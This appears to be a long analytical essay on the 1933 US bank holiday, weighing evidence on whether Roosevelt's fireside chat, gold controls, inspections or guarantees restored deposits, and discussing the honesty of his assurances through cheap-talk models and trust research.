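Currency in circulation fell from $7.25 billion on 8 March to $6.98 billion on 15 March, $6.32 billion on 22 March and $6.07 billion on 29 March, according to the Federal Reserve figures that Silber uses. The fall reversed two-thirds of the $1.78 billion increase in the four weeks to 8 March. It was not seasonal, since the total moved by no more than $110 million in the same weeks of 1930, 1931 and 1932.

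These figures are only a rough guide to what frightened depositors did. The official count includes all currency outside the Treasury and the Reserve Banks, even cash in the vaults of ordinary banks, which were building up their supplies to reopen. Businesses also had a backlog of cash to deposit. The *New York Times* reported that on 14 March money was arriving from private hoards and from "the tills of business houses". A grocer who couldn't bank his takings for a week would have deposited them whatever Roosevelt said.

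Only 15 percent of the February and March increase had gone back by 15 March, and another 37 percent followed in the next week. Depositors may have waited to see whether the banks paid out before trusting them. The reopening timetable may also explain the delay, since banks in smaller places could not open until 15 March at the earliest.

### The jump in share prices

The New York Stock Exchange reopened on 15 March, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large industrial companies, rose 15.34 percent, its largest one-day percentage gain on record. But the exchange had been shut since 3 March, so the gain reflected nearly two weeks of news. Silber tests whether the gain was unusual even for a closure that long.

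He first expresses it as a continuously compounded return, which is the natural logarithm of 1.1534, or 14.27 percent. He then measures how much the index normally moved. Between Roosevelt's election and 3 March, its daily returns had a standard deviation of 2.48 percent. If each day's movement is independent of the last, the standard deviation over several days grows with the square root of the number of days. Silber counts eight trading days from 3 to 15 March, leaving out Saturdays, which gives

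*t* = 14.27 / (2.48 × √8) ≈ 2.03.

Chance alone would produce a movement that large, up or down, slightly less than 5 percent of the time. Three other share indexes give values between 2.22 and 3.23.

The result for the Dow depends on which months count as normal. From January 1932 to the election, the standard deviation was 3.45 percent, which would lower *t* to about 1.46, too low to be significant. Silber has a good reason for using the later months, since a separate test shows that the market had become calmer.

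His test shows that investors probably liked something that happened between 3 and 15 March, but not what it was. The *Wall Street Journal* credited the Emergency Banking Act. The *Chicago Tribune* praised the reopening of the banks, but also Roosevelt's bills to cut federal spending by $500 million and to legalise and tax beer. If the exchange had traded on Saturday 11 March and again early on Monday, the change in share prices would have been a fair measure of what investors thought of the speech.

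### What came back before Roosevelt spoke

The table shows Wigmore's daily gold figures for the New York Reserve Bank, along with currency figures and the events that might explain both. The currency figures are Silber's, except the one for 11 March, which is Wigmore's.

| Date | Event | Gold in New York ($ million) | Currency in circulation ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Roosevelt takes office | 381 | – |
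| 6 March | The national closure begins | 413 | – |
| 7 March | The Treasury tells member banks to bring their gold to the Reserve Banks | 417 | – |
| 8 March | The Federal Reserve threatens to publish gold hoarders' names | 698 | 7.25 |
| 9 March | Congress passes the Emergency Banking Act | – | – |
| 10 March | Roosevelt bans gold withdrawals without Treasury permission | – | – |
| 11 March | Roosevelt publishes the reopening timetable | 725 | 7.5 |
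| 12 March | Roosevelt gives the address | – | – |
| 13 March | The first banks reopen | 726 | – |
| 15 March | The stock exchange reopens | 762 | 6.98 |
| 29 March | – | 865 | 6.07 |
| 12 April | Last weekly figure before the dollar floats | – | 5.86 |

Gold holdings in New York rose by $344 million between 4 and 11 March. The historian Eric Rauchway points out in *Panic and confidence* (2024) that the steepest rise came between the inauguration and the fireside chat. He takes this as a sign that the new administration's actions had already restored some confidence.

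But most of that rise probably came from other Reserve Banks. They had refused to help New York before the closure, but on 7 March the Federal Reserve Board made five of them lend it $245 million, as Wigmore records. New York's gold rose by $281 million the next day. Without the loan, it would have gained only about $99 million that week.

Gold was still coming back across the country, though. According to a press report in Papers Past, printed in New Zealand on 13 March but evidently written before the speech, $200 million in gold returned to the Federal Reserve System that week. People were trying to hand in gold teeth and watches, and one man telephoned a New York bank to say he had $700,000 in gold. The Federal Reserve later calculated that $370 million in gold coin and gold certificates (notes exchangeable for gold) came back between 4 and 15 March. This was about $50 million more than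 had gone out since New Year, according to Liberty Street Economics (2012).

If the newspaper's estimate is about right, more than half of that $370 million had returned before Roosevelt spoke. Dighe puts the total currency returned by the end of March, including gold, at just over $1.2 billion. So about a sixth of that total came back too early for the speech to have caused it.

Fear of exposure explains the early return of gold better than the speech does. On 8 March the Federal Reserve announced that on 15 March it would publish the names of people who had withdrawn gold since 1 February and not returned it. No law required people to give up gold they already held until Roosevelt ordered it on 5 April. The Federal Reserve's annual report attributed the return partly to the possible publication of names and partly to the public's sense of civic duty. Some of the gold may also have belonged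 to banks, since the Treasury had told member banks on 7 March to bring theirs in.

After the speech, gold holders still faced the threat of being named. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Request to Compile List of Persons Withdrawing Gold and Gold Certificates* (1933) is dated 20 March, five days after the names were supposed to appear. So it is also unclear how much the speech contributed to people returning $260 million in gold in the second half of March.

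By Dighe's account, gold made up more than half of the money that came back in March, so the threat could explain a large part of the return. It cannot explain the rest, because it did not apply to people who kept ordinary notes at home. Currency in circulation fell by $910 million between 15 and 29 March, and subtracting $260 million for gold leaves about $650 million in ordinary money.

### The gold controls and the devaluation

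Wigmore doubts that Roosevelt's effect on public confidence was a large part of the explanation, though he admits this is an intuition. He points out that the business press began criticising Roosevelt within weeks. He instead credits the controls on gold and foreign exchange, which bound depositors whether or not they trusted Roosevelt. Before March, anyone with an American bank deposit could demand gold. Afterwards, only foreigners, who had about $600 million in deposits, might still have been able to claim it, and the country had $3.7 billion in gold.

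This conclusion follows from Wigmore's view that New York was short only of gold. The New York Reserve Bank lost 61 percent of its gold between 1 February and 4 March, but he reports that it could still have issued $9 billion in notes when the banks closed. New York's largest banks had $5.7 billion in assets they could quickly turn into cash, against $5.8 billion in demand deposits and borrowings from the Federal Reserve. They told the governor that they would rather stay open and take a beating than ask for a bank holiday. If Wigmore is right about the shortage, stopping gold withdrawals was the obvious cure.

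The argument is strong for New York and for large depositors, but weaker for a saver in Cleveland. Notes and deposits are both in dollars and would lose value equally in a devaluation, so neither the controls nor the prospect of devaluation gave her a reason to prefer the bank. The exception would be someone who had withdrawn notes to exchange for gold and no longer had a use for them. Dighe similarly objects that such measures do not sound like confidence builders and cannot explain why people queued to deposit ordinary money.

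The devaluation itself also came too late to explain the return of currency. The dollar did not begin to float until after 18 April, and by 12 April currency in circulation had already fallen to $5.86 billion, reversing 78 percent of the earlier increase. In March people did expect a devaluation, but Wigmore argues that the same expectation had helped cause the panic in February.

On 8 March Roosevelt told reporters off the record that a managed currency ought to be permanent, and two days later he told them, "I am keeping my finger on gold." Rauchway argues that if people had withdrawn gold because they feared devaluation, these hints should have made them keep it, yet they were bringing it back. Few depositors can have known about off-the-record remarks, and the threat of publicity gave them another reason to return their gold. Still, Wigmore's account doesn't easily explain why so many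 people gave up gold at the old price just before it became worth more.

Wigmore and the economist Peter Temin make a broader argument in *The End of One Big Deflation* (1988). They attribute the whole economy's recovery, which began in the second quarter of 1933, to a change of policy regime, meaning the rules by which people expect a government to act. Hoover had defended the gold standard even when this pushed prices down. Roosevelt abandoned it and promised to raise prices, and the devaluation was the clearest sign that he meant it. Industrial shares doubled in price between March and July. Temin and Wigmore think this rise was "hardly the result" of the bank holiday, which they believe contained bad news about the economy. In a later version that Silber quotes, they describe markets in Roosevelt's first month as "quiet and little changed".

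Silber replies that Temin and Wigmore have ignored the Dow's 15.34 percent rise on 15 March. He is right, but the Dow closed at about 62 that day and, by Wigmore's figures, was still at 62 on 15 April before reaching 109 in July. Investors seem to have reacted once to the events surrounding the bank holiday and again, much more strongly, as the dollar fell. Temin and Wigmore may therefore be right about the economic recovery even if Silber is right about the banks.

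### The closure, the new law and the inspections

Historians have also disagreed about which domestic measures mattered, and Dighe surveys their explanations. In 1947 Broadus Mitchell gave most of the credit to the fireside chat, and thought Roosevelt's words and tone more effective than any number of statutes. Arthur Schlesinger instead stressed how the bank closure itself and the passage of the Emergency Banking Act in one day lifted people's spirits. Charles Beard and George Smith compared the closure to slapping a hysterical person in the face.

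The slap is a poor analogy because state governors had already closed many banks, which made the panic worse. A national closure was different mainly because it left no state with open banks where people would rush to withdraw before those closed too. That could stop a run while the banks stayed closed, but it does not explain why people deposited money on 13 March instead of withdrawing more.

Silber credits the implicit guarantee that he finds in the Act, and Dighe credits the inspection of the banks. The effects of these two and the speech cannot be separated by date. Roosevelt finished speaking late on Sunday evening, and the first banks opened on Monday morning with their licences and access to new currency already in place. Until then, most people had nowhere to deposit their notes.

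Some depositors probably knew of the inspections only because Roosevelt had described them, so the effect of the speech is hard to separate from that of the inspections. A fair test would compare what happened with the same week without the speech, when officials would still have licensed the banks and newspapers would still have printed the timetable Roosevelt had issued on Saturday. The speech probably did more than the timetable alone would have done to prevent a new run on the first morning, when depositors had not yet seen any reopened bank pay out. By the following week, people could judge the banks by what they had done.

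*Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023) notes that the few earlier studies of the bank holiday relied on narrative accounts and did not test their theories. The paper uses data on individual banks to study how depositors responded to each bank's reopening date. It calls Roosevelt's assurance "likely a necessary feature" of the recovery in confidence, but does not test that claim.

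### Evidence from radio ownership

Economists have used the 1930 census figures on radio ownership to compare places where many people could hear broadcasts with places where few could.

Ziebarth (2016), in *The Radio and Bank Distress in the Great Depression*, finds that radio may have made the bank runs worse. He starts from a model in which some depositors act on what they know privately, while others first hear a public signal about how many people have already withdrawn. If the signal is bad, a run becomes more likely as more people hear it.

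Ziebarth compares the fall in bank deposits between 1930 and 1933 in counties with different levels of radio ownership. After allowing for unemployment, farm values, wages, population and differences between states and Federal Reserve districts, he finds that deposits fell 2.4 to 4.3 points more for each extra 10 percentage points of radio ownership. He estimates that without radio the average fall would have been one-eleventh to one-sixth smaller.

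Counties with many radios may have differed in other ways that hurt their banks, so Ziebarth also uses ground conductivity and woodland, which affected radio reception, to isolate differences in radio ownership that should have been unrelated to banking. The estimate is no longer statistically significant at the usual levels when he uses both measures, although it is with conductivity alone. He also has no record of what the stations broadcast, and his model predicts much smaller effects than he finds in the data.

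Two of Ziebarth's results bear on March 1933. Nearly all the effect had appeared by 1932. He thinks this is because everyone already knew by the last panic that the banks were in trouble. And the counties with more radios were still as far behind in 1936 as in 1933. If hearing Roosevelt had been much more persuasive than reading about him, those counties might have regained some of their lost deposits. This is only weak evidence against a large effect of the speech, because Ziebarth has one figure a year and cannot separate the panic from the weeks after it.

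In a 2020 working paper, *Fireside Chats*, Mathieu Pedemonte, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds that one of Roosevelt's later talks changed what people did with their money. In that talk, on 28 April 1935, Roosevelt promoted public works jobs and the bill that became the Social Security Act. Pedemonte uses weekly figures for bank debits (money leaving accounts) in about 260 cities. He treats debits as a measure of spending on durable goods because they closely follow department store sales. He compares the month before the talk with the month after to test whether debits rose more in cities where more households had radios.

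Debits rose more in cities where more households had radios. In Pedemonte's main estimate, a city where every household had a radio would have seen debits rise by about 22 percent more than a city with none. Real cities differed much less. One standard deviation in radio ownership was 15.5 percentage points, which corresponds to an increase of 3.4 percent in Pedemonte's slides (0.155 × 0.218) and 3.6 percent within two weeks in the introduction to his paper. The result hardly changes when he controls for newspaper circulation, home ownership or unemployment, and the cumulative difference between cities disappears after about six months.

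Pedemonte finds no effect from the two talks of 1934, in which Roosevelt mostly answered his critics. Pooling three other addresses that each contained an announcement, he finds a smaller and shorter increase, though debits in the more exposed cities were already uneven before them. He concludes that listeners responded to the policies Roosevelt announced, not simply to hearing him. If so, the March 1933 address should have been effective, because it told people which banks would open and when.

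But the 1935 result does not necessarily apply to 1933. Pedemonte measures money leaving bank accounts and finds that deposits fell in the more exposed states after the 1935 talk, probably because people who expected a pension felt less need to save. In March 1933 Roosevelt wanted listeners to put money back in the bank. Pedemonte could not examine that address because the bank holiday left a gap in the data on bank debits. The Cleveland Fed says its posted version is the one *The Review of Economics and Statistics* accepted, so the 2024 journal article presumably has the same gap.

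### The missing test

Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of the March 1933 speech. A researcher would need daily deposits and withdrawals at individual banks for the week beginning 13 March, and a measure of how many people near each bank heard Roosevelt. Jaremski and colleagues have the reopening dates, but their balance sheets are from June 1932 and June 1933, too far apart to show what happened in one week. Daily cash records may survive, since Wigmore found the daily gold figures in the New York Reserve Bank's archive.

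The researcher could then compare banks that were in similar condition and opened on the same day in the same Federal Reserve district, but differed in how many of their customers could hear the address. Radio ownership alone would be a poor measure of this because, if Ziebarth is right, places with more radios had lost more deposits before March and so had more money to come back. Areas where a station broke down that night or reception was unusually bad would make a better comparison, provided that depositors there had withdrawn about as much in February as depositors elsewhere.

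Even this would probably understate the speech's effect. People who missed the broadcast could read the speech in Monday's newspapers, or leave their money in the bank because their neighbours had listened.

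## Did the assurances prove true?

Roosevelt told listeners that the country would not have another epidemic of bank failures, and he was right. An average of 1,699 banks a year suspended business from 1930 to 1932, compared with 45 a year from 1934 to 1940. His other assurances have a more mixed record.

### Why so few banks failed afterwards

Federal deposit insurance began on 1 January 1934, so it was in force throughout the second period. Friedman and Schwartz called it the most important structural change in banking to come out of the panic. The limit, which later rose to $5,000, covered the deposits of most households and small businesses, so they no longer had any reason to join a run.

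Deposit insurance cannot explain why the panic did not return in the nine months before coverage began. Jaremski and colleagues also doubt that depositors in March were counting on insurance, because Roosevelt showed no willingness to compromise on it until the end of May.

During those months the authorities kept the weakest banks shut and began putting capital into many of the others. Jesse Jones, the RFC's chairman, told the American Bankers' Association on 5 September, "Half the banks represented in this room are insolvent". According to Dighe, Jones estimated a month later that banks needed another $1.2 billion of capital to qualify for insurance. The RFC eventually invested $1.17 billion in 6,105 banks, and by the end of June 1934 it owned 23.6 percent of the capital of all insured banks.

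Jones wanted reluctant bankers to sell him shares, so he had a reason to exaggerate. But 6,105 equals about two-fifths of the number of commercial banks operating at the end of 1933, which suggests that banks licensed in March were often short of capital. Ballantine admitted that some licensed banks needed more capital, though he said very few needed a conservator, an official appointed to take charge of a troubled bank. Jaremski and colleagues found that some licensed banks closed again within weeks.

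Deposit insurance is probably the main reason for the lack of runs after 1933, but insuring the banks as they stood in March would have cost much more. Roosevelt's forecast came true partly because of a large capital programme that had barely started when he spoke, and partly because of an insurance scheme he opposed.

### Depositors whose banks stayed shut

Roosevelt had warned that some people would lose money. On 12 April, a month after he spoke, 4,215 banks were still closed. Their deposits of nearly $4 billion equaled about an eighth of what all operating banks held at the end of the year.

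Many of these depositors did better than they might have feared. According to Dighe, only 303 of the 1,417 Federal Reserve member banks still closed on 16 March went into receivership or liquidation. Most of the others reopened under new charters or after raising capital. At the end of 1933, about 1,900 banks with $1.2 billion in deposits still had no licence.

The fall from $4 billion to $1.2 billion may overstate what depositors recovered, since a reorganised bank did not necessarily repay everyone in full. Before March, a few creditors or shareholders could block a reorganisation by refusing to agree. Awalt borrowed an idea from bankruptcy law to overcome such holdouts, and his draft became Title II of the Emergency Banking Act. It helped banks reopen sooner, but it could also force depositors to accept terms they had opposed.

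Depositors still had $1.2 billion tied up in these banks at the end of 1933. If the banks' assets had yielded 75 percent of what they owed, the long-run average for failed national banks, depositors would have lost roughly $300 million. The true figure could be well above or below this, because most of the banks were state banks and some later reopened. The estimate also leaves out the harm caused by the delay. Awalt recalls that the government helped set up a new bank in Detroit and pay out a large percentage of the frozen deposits there, but people in many small towns had no bank for months. The president of the retailer Sears, Roebuck warned of a "continuing paralysis of business" in rural areas.

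Roosevelt had also said that reopened banks would be able to meet every legitimate call for cash. But almost 2,200 state banks reopened in March only under restrictions, a category he had not mentioned. In Massachusetts, restricted banks could at first pay out no more than $10, for food, fuel and medicine. Most restricted banks could take new deposits and repay those freely, so a depositor who had left her savings in the bank could be worse off than one who had withdrawn hers in February and then redeposited them.

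How well Roosevelt's assurances held up depended heavily on where a depositor lived. Jaremski and colleagues calculate that fewer than 35 percent of banks in Wisconsin, Vermont and Iowa fully reopened in March, compared with more than 95 percent in Rhode Island and Wyoming. Roosevelt had told people with money in state banks outside the Federal Reserve System that they had no occasion to worry. By 29 March, 521 of 576 such banks in the Dallas Federal Reserve district had a full licence, but only 892 of 2,337 did in the Chicago district.

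### The new currency

Roosevelt called the new notes sound because good assets backed them. That was true, but the backing did not protect the dollar's value in gold. On 5 April he ordered people to give up their gold, and in January 1934 he raised its official price from $20.67 to $35 an ounce, so that a dollar was worth about 41 percent less gold. Someone who returned $1,000 in gold coin in March 1933 got $1,000 in notes or deposits, but at the new price the gold in those coins was worth about $1,693. She could not legally have kept the coins, however, and she could still pay her rent with the dollars she received.

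### Banks that reopened late

Roosevelt said that a bank opening on a later day was "in exactly the same status" as one opening on Monday. In a study published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2025, Jaremski and colleagues examined whether depositors treated the two alike. Their July 2023 working paper gives the estimates in detail.

Researchers took balance sheets for June 1932 and June 1933 from a Rand McNally directory, then the most widely used source on individual banks. They matched these with internal Federal Reserve lists of the banks that reopened each week. Of the 16,790 commercial banks in business when the national closure began, 11,793 had fully reopened by the end of March, nearly 85 percent of them in the first week.

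In March, officials were more likely to reopen larger banks and those with more cash and capital. Among banks in the same state, an extra 10 percentage points of cash relative to deposits raised the chance of a March reopening by about 10 percentage points, and an extra 10 points of capital relative to assets raised it by about 4.

A model using these and other recorded characteristics correctly predicts 77 percent of the decisions. Guessing that every bank reopened in March would have been right 69 percent of the time, so much of what determined when a bank reopened was not in its published accounts. Officials had some private knowledge. Every version of the model predicts an early reopening for the Harriman National Bank in New York, which looked large and liquid in its accounts. It did not reopen early, and in 1934 a court convicted its president of bank fraud. Officials also had to guess,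 because nobody knew what many loans were worth.

A late reopening date was therefore a real but unreliable sign of weakness. Jaremski and colleagues measured how depositors reacted to it by comparing how each bank's balance sheet changed between June 1932 and June 1933. They included only banks that had fully reopened by July, and controlled for differences between states and for local economic and political conditions.

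| Comparison | Measure | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| Banks fully reopened in March, against those fully reopened from April to June | Assets | 15 percent higher |
| The same banks | Deposits | About a fifth higher |
| The same banks | Cash relative to deposits | 2.7 percentage points lower |
| State banks outside the Federal Reserve: fully open in March, against closed until later | Assets | 16.6 percent higher |
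| State banks outside the Federal Reserve: open under restrictions in March, against closed until later | Assets | 5 percent higher |
| Counties with an extra 10 percentage points of banks fully reopened in March | Deposits in 1933 | 6.1 percent higher |
| The same counties | Deposits in 1941 | 1.8 percent higher |

Depositors seem to have paid more attention to when a bank reopened than to its accounts. Even the late-reopening banks with the most capital and cash had weaker deposit growth than the weakest-looking banks that had reopened in March. More capital helped banks that reopened late keep their deposits but made little difference to those that reopened early.

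Part of this gap could have arisen simply because banks shut in March could not take in the money people were bringing back that month. Jaremski and colleagues answer that restricted banks could usually accept new deposits too, yet gained much less than fully open ones. This shows that being able to accept deposits was not enough to attract them. It is less helpful for measuring stigma, because depositors had an obvious reason to avoid a bank that would pay out only $10, whatever they thought of its reopening date.

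Banks that reopened late may also have been worse in ways that their accounts did not show. If officials knew this about some of them, local people may have known it too, and would have stayed away even without the signal. Jaremski and colleagues checked for this by comparing towns with different numbers of banks, reasoning that people know less about each bank where there are many. The factors that predicted reopening were much the same in all the towns. This result is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison tests how officials chose banks more directly than how depositors did.

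Among national banks that reported every year from 1928 to 1940, those that reopened in March 1933 were 6.6 percent larger in 1932 than those that reopened later, after adjusting for region and population. By the end of 1933 they were 39.6 percent larger, and the difference stayed between 30 and 40 percent until 1940, according to NBER's *Lessons from the Federal Bank Holiday of 1933* (2023). By then, late-reopening banks that had been strong in 1932 had partly caught up in deposits, but the weaker ones had not.

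Jaremski and colleagues conclude that depositors relied on what the dates revealed about the banks. If depositors had relied on a promise to support every reopened bank, as Silber argues, the two groups should soon have converged. This is a good argument about the size of the gap in 1933, but it is less convincing about why the gap lasted. From 1934 most small depositors had insurance wherever they banked, and those who had switched banks in March had little reason to switch back. Habit may therefore account for some of the apparent distrust over the decade.

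Roosevelt's exact words also covered a shorter period than the study does. He referred to banks that opened on one of the days after Monday, while the study mainly compares reopenings in March with those in the following three months. Woodin, however, had extended the assurance to banks licensed later. The latest abstract reports slower deposit growth at comparable or stronger banks that reopened "even a few days or weeks later", so the stigma may also have affected some banks within the original timetable.

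The assurance was good enough for depositors. Few banks failed in the following years, so someone who put her money in a fully reopened bank was unlikely to lose it, even if the bank had reopened later than others. The late banks had the same licence and access to support as the early ones, but the public did not treat the two groups equally. Some sound banks lost business because an overworked official had not reached their files in time.

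The harm to their towns seems to have been small. Jaremski and colleagues found no measurable link between the share of a county's banks that reopened in March and its later growth in retail sales, wholesale sales, manufacturing or the number of people filing tax returns. Retail sales growth from 1933 to 1935 probably differed by less than 3 percent between a county where every bank fully reopened in March and one where none did. The margin of error for manufacturing is about six times as wide, so a sizeable effect there is still possible. However, counties with more banks under restrictions had slightly weaker retail sales.

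Jaremski and colleagues suggest that businesses could still borrow because the RFC, the Reserve Banks and other federal agencies lent to them directly or shared the risk with local banks. They argue that modern governments may therefore worry too much about stigma when they rescue every bank on equal terms. They may be right, but their evidence suggests only that sorting banks openly did little harm in a country that was also building large public lending programmes.

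### Was it honest to vouch for the banks?

Even if Roosevelt was right about the banks, he may have claimed to know more than he did. He said the first banks to open were ones "already found to be sound", a day after Awalt had warned him there might be exceptions. Jones later wrote that "a great many unsound banks were allowed to resume business". Walter Wyatt remembered that some banks were in better condition than officials had thought and others were in much worse condition.

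The Bank of America, founded by A. P. Giannini, was the most important doubtful case, with about a million depositors in California. Awalt had argued for its licence, but he knew many of its assets would be slow to sell. He thought it could stay open only if the San Francisco Reserve Bank supplied all its available cash. Roosevelt told Awalt and Woodin that he knew nothing about the bank and that the decision was theirs, but he agreed that they should do everything they could to win over the Reserve Bank.

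While Awalt and Woodin argued with the Reserve Bank by telephone, California's two senators sat for some time in Woodin's outer office. Awalt insists that political pressure did not open this bank or any other he knew of, and rejects a claim in a history of the bank that the Hearst newspaper interests had saved it. Banks were slightly less likely to reopen in March in counties that had voted more heavily for Roosevelt, even after allowing for the fall in local retail sales, which does not suggest that the administration was simply rewarding its supporters. Jaremski and colleagues speculate that officials were courting places that were not yet loyal to Roosevelt, but they have no direct evidence.

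Survival is often the best evidence that a bank was sound, but the Bank of America's survival is weaker evidence because the licence and the promised cash helped it survive. If the government had kept the bank closed, frightened depositors and falling asset prices might have seemed to prove the San Francisco Reserve Bank right.

Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2021) defend the officials' part in the rescue, arguing in *The Logic and Legitimacy of Bank Supervision* that federal supervisors had identified troubled banks throughout the early 1930s but lacked the power to close them. Roosevelt gave them that power, and by keeping some banks shut they made his claims about the others credible. On this view, the rescue needed both his political skill and their technical judgement. Conti-Brown and Vanatta consider their argument similar to Silber's, but say that he mostly ignores the supervisors' role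 in making the guarantee work.

In an earlier draft, *Bank Supervision, the Great Depression, and the Creation of the New Deal*, Vanatta and Conti-Brown (2020) call supervision "haphazard" and "arbitrary" as well as "technocratic" and "disciplined". Others have been harsher. The historian Robert Fuller called the review "a grand charade", and Elmus Wicker thought the review worked but questioned licensing banks without fixed standards or a right of appeal.

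Fuller goes too far, because the banks that officials chose did tend to have more cash and capital. Conti-Brown and Vanatta are right that refusing thousands of licences gave some meaning to the ones that were granted. But a supervisor's judgement can be better than none and still be much less reliable than Roosevelt said. Their argument is a better defence of letting supervisors decide which banks could reopen than of telling the public that supervisors had already found those banks sound.

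The best defence of Roosevelt's assurances is that calling a bank safe can help make it safe. Even a sound bank may survive only if its depositors expect it to. A president who calls it safe, and has good reason to think people will believe him, is not deceiving them. Many loans were also worth more if the banking system recovered than if it collapsed. Moley wrote that nobody could be sure until later "how high the tide of confidence would rise". On the Sunday night, therefore, it was not yet settled whether some banks were sound.

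Full candour would also have hurt people. If Roosevelt had said that there might be exceptions, he could not have named them, and depositors might have run on every bank, as Frederick Lewis Allen suspected. Waiting for proper examinations would have kept people from their savings in sound banks for much longer. Roosevelt had also arranged for the Reserve Banks to supply cash and had promised to ask Congress to cover their losses, so he was not asking depositors to bear all the risk.

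Confidence could not make up the shortfall at an insolvent bank, which needed earnings or new capital. Its depositors were relying on support that Roosevelt had not described. If a large licensed bank had failed that Tuesday, people who had just returned their savings on his word might have lost the money.

Roosevelt's assurance was more acceptable than Hoover's because Roosevelt's government had closed the weakest banks and was prepared to bear losses at the others. The argument that confidence in the banks would make them safe cannot explain the difference, because Hoover could have used it too in 1932. He also wanted to make the banks safe by getting people to believe in them, and some of those who trusted him lost their savings.

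Many people who had withdrawn money from weak banks since 1930 had been right to do so, and they deserved an accurate account of what the government had checked. Dighe is therefore too lenient on Roosevelt in suggesting that it was fitting for the public to be credulous about the review because the panic had been irrational.

Roosevelt's forecast that money would be safe in a reopened bank was defensible, because he was using the government's power to make it come true. His statement that those banks had already been "found to be sound" is much harder to defend. It described work that officials either had or had not done by the time he spoke, so public confidence on Monday could not make it true. He could have said that officials had chosen the banks on the best information they had, and that the Reserve Banks were ready to supply them with cash. That would have been accurate without inviting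 people to guess at the exceptions, though it might have calmed them less.

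## What makes official reassurance credible after a shutdown?

Almost every official who ends a shutdown wants people to come back, and people know it. Roosevelt would have wanted depositors to trust the reopened banks even if the inspectors had done their work badly, so a depositor had good reason to ask why his words should change her mind.

### When listeners can believe costless words

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, commits the speaker to nothing and can't be checked by anyone. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In it, a sender knows something a receiver does not. He tells her whatever he likes, and she then takes an action that affects them both. If they want different things, he in effect tells her only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and she acts on her best guess for that range.

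A common textbook version shows how this works. Suppose a bank's soundness is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and an official knows the number. A depositor wants to leave that share of her savings in the bank, so at 0.6 she would want to leave 60 percent. The official wants her to leave that share plus a small amount *b*. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the share she leaves and the share that person prefers.

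If *b* is zero, he can tell her the exact number and she can believe him, but not if *b* is 0.1, because he would always want to exaggerate and she would learn to discount what he said. He can still give her useful information by calling the bank "weak" if the number is below 0.3 and "sound" if it is above. She leaves 15 percent in the bank after hearing "weak" and 65 percent after hearing "sound". At exactly 0.3 he would like her to leave 40 percent, which is equally far from both, so he gains nothing by cheating.

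The boundary between the two words lies at ½ − 2*b*. If *b* doubles to 0.2, the boundary falls to 0.1. "Sound" then covers nine-tenths of the possible values, and when she hears it she leaves 55 percent, compared with 50 percent if she had not heard from him. Once *b* reaches 0.25, nothing he says can change her decision. More generally, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, a speaker can reveal everything to listeners who share his interests and nothing useful to listeners whose interests are directly opposed to his.

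Depositors may ignore even an official who intends to be honest. If they do, he has no reason to choose his words carefully, so they are right to ignore him. Hoover was close to this position by February 1933.

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue that economists are wrong both when they assume that talking will solve a problem and when they assume that talk is never credible because it is costless. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987), costless messages help keep firms from all entering a market that has room for only one, but cannot fully coordinate the firms if their interests conflict even slightly.

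A bank run is an easier problem in one respect. The depositors of a sound bank would all prefer that nobody ran, so a public request alone can be enough to keep them from running. But an official would make the same request if the bank were insolvent, so Roosevelt's words alone could not show his listeners that the banks were sound.

### Commitments, checks and admitted limits

An official's reassurance is more credible than words alone if he would lose something by being wrong. The insolvent bank in the earlier example had $95 of assets and $100 of deposits. Guaranteeing its deposits would cost the government $5, while guaranteeing a sound bank would cost nothing, so a guarantee from a government that dislikes losing money is some evidence that the bank is sound. The depositor doesn't have to work this out, because if the government can pay, she gets her $100 back whether or not the bank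 is sound.

A government guarantee moves the doubt from the bank to the government. In September 2008 Ireland guaranteed nearly all the liabilities of its main banks, and the cost of supporting them helped force it to seek an international rescue two years later. Roosevelt's reassurance in 1933 cost less to back because officials had kept the worst banks shut, but part of that backing was a promise to ask Congress for money.

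Speakers can also make claims that listeners can check. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of "verifiable disclosure", in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. In these models, listeners can learn something from silence. Suppose three banks are worth 90, 60 and 30, and investors know only the average. If all three keep quiet, investors value each at 60, so the best bank publishes its accounts. Investors then value the other two at 45 each, so the middle bank publishes too, and everyone can identify the worst one. The argument depends on investors knowing that the silent banks could have published.

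Most official statements fall between these two models, since officials can lie but may be punished for it later. An official who will still be in office when the facts come out has more to lose by lying than one who is leaving next week.

Admitting bad news makes reassurance more credible. In the two-word example, a depositor learns something from "sound" only because the official sometimes says "weak". Roosevelt's warning that some banks would not reopen therefore made his assurance about the others more believable, especially as thousands of banks did stay shut. But admitting a limit is only talk unless somebody can see the official acting on it.

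### Research on trust

Psychologists have studied the same problem by asking people whom they trust and what would change their minds. Slovic (1993) made the best-known claim, in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked people how much various news events at a large nuclear plant in their community would raise or lower their trust, and bad news had much more effect. Because the news was hypothetical, the ratings do not show how trust changes over months of dealing with an agency.

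Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found a similar imbalance among 396 people in Britain asked about genetically modified food. Poortinga and Pidgeon also considered whether people who already dislike the technology find bad news about it easier to believe. In the two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), people's existing trust in the nuclear or food industry mattered, as did whether the news was good or bad.

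An experiment suggests that the imbalance depends on whether people experience an outcome or have it described to them. Zhu, Yao and Jiang (2023), in *Vulnerability or resilience?*, had Chinese students play a game in which they could take a safe ¥10 or trust a partner to divide ¥30. The partner, secretly a computer, either split the money equally or kept ¥22. Students then rated on a nine-point scale how willing they were to take the risk again. Among those who experienced the outcome, a bad partner lowered willingness by 1.32 points, while a good one raised it by only 0.40. A separate group who were given a description instead showed no such imbalance.

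The groups had only about 35 students each and the main result was barely significant, so the study needs repeating. If the result holds, someone whose own bank had failed in 1931 would have been much harder to win back than someone who had read about bank failures in the newspaper.

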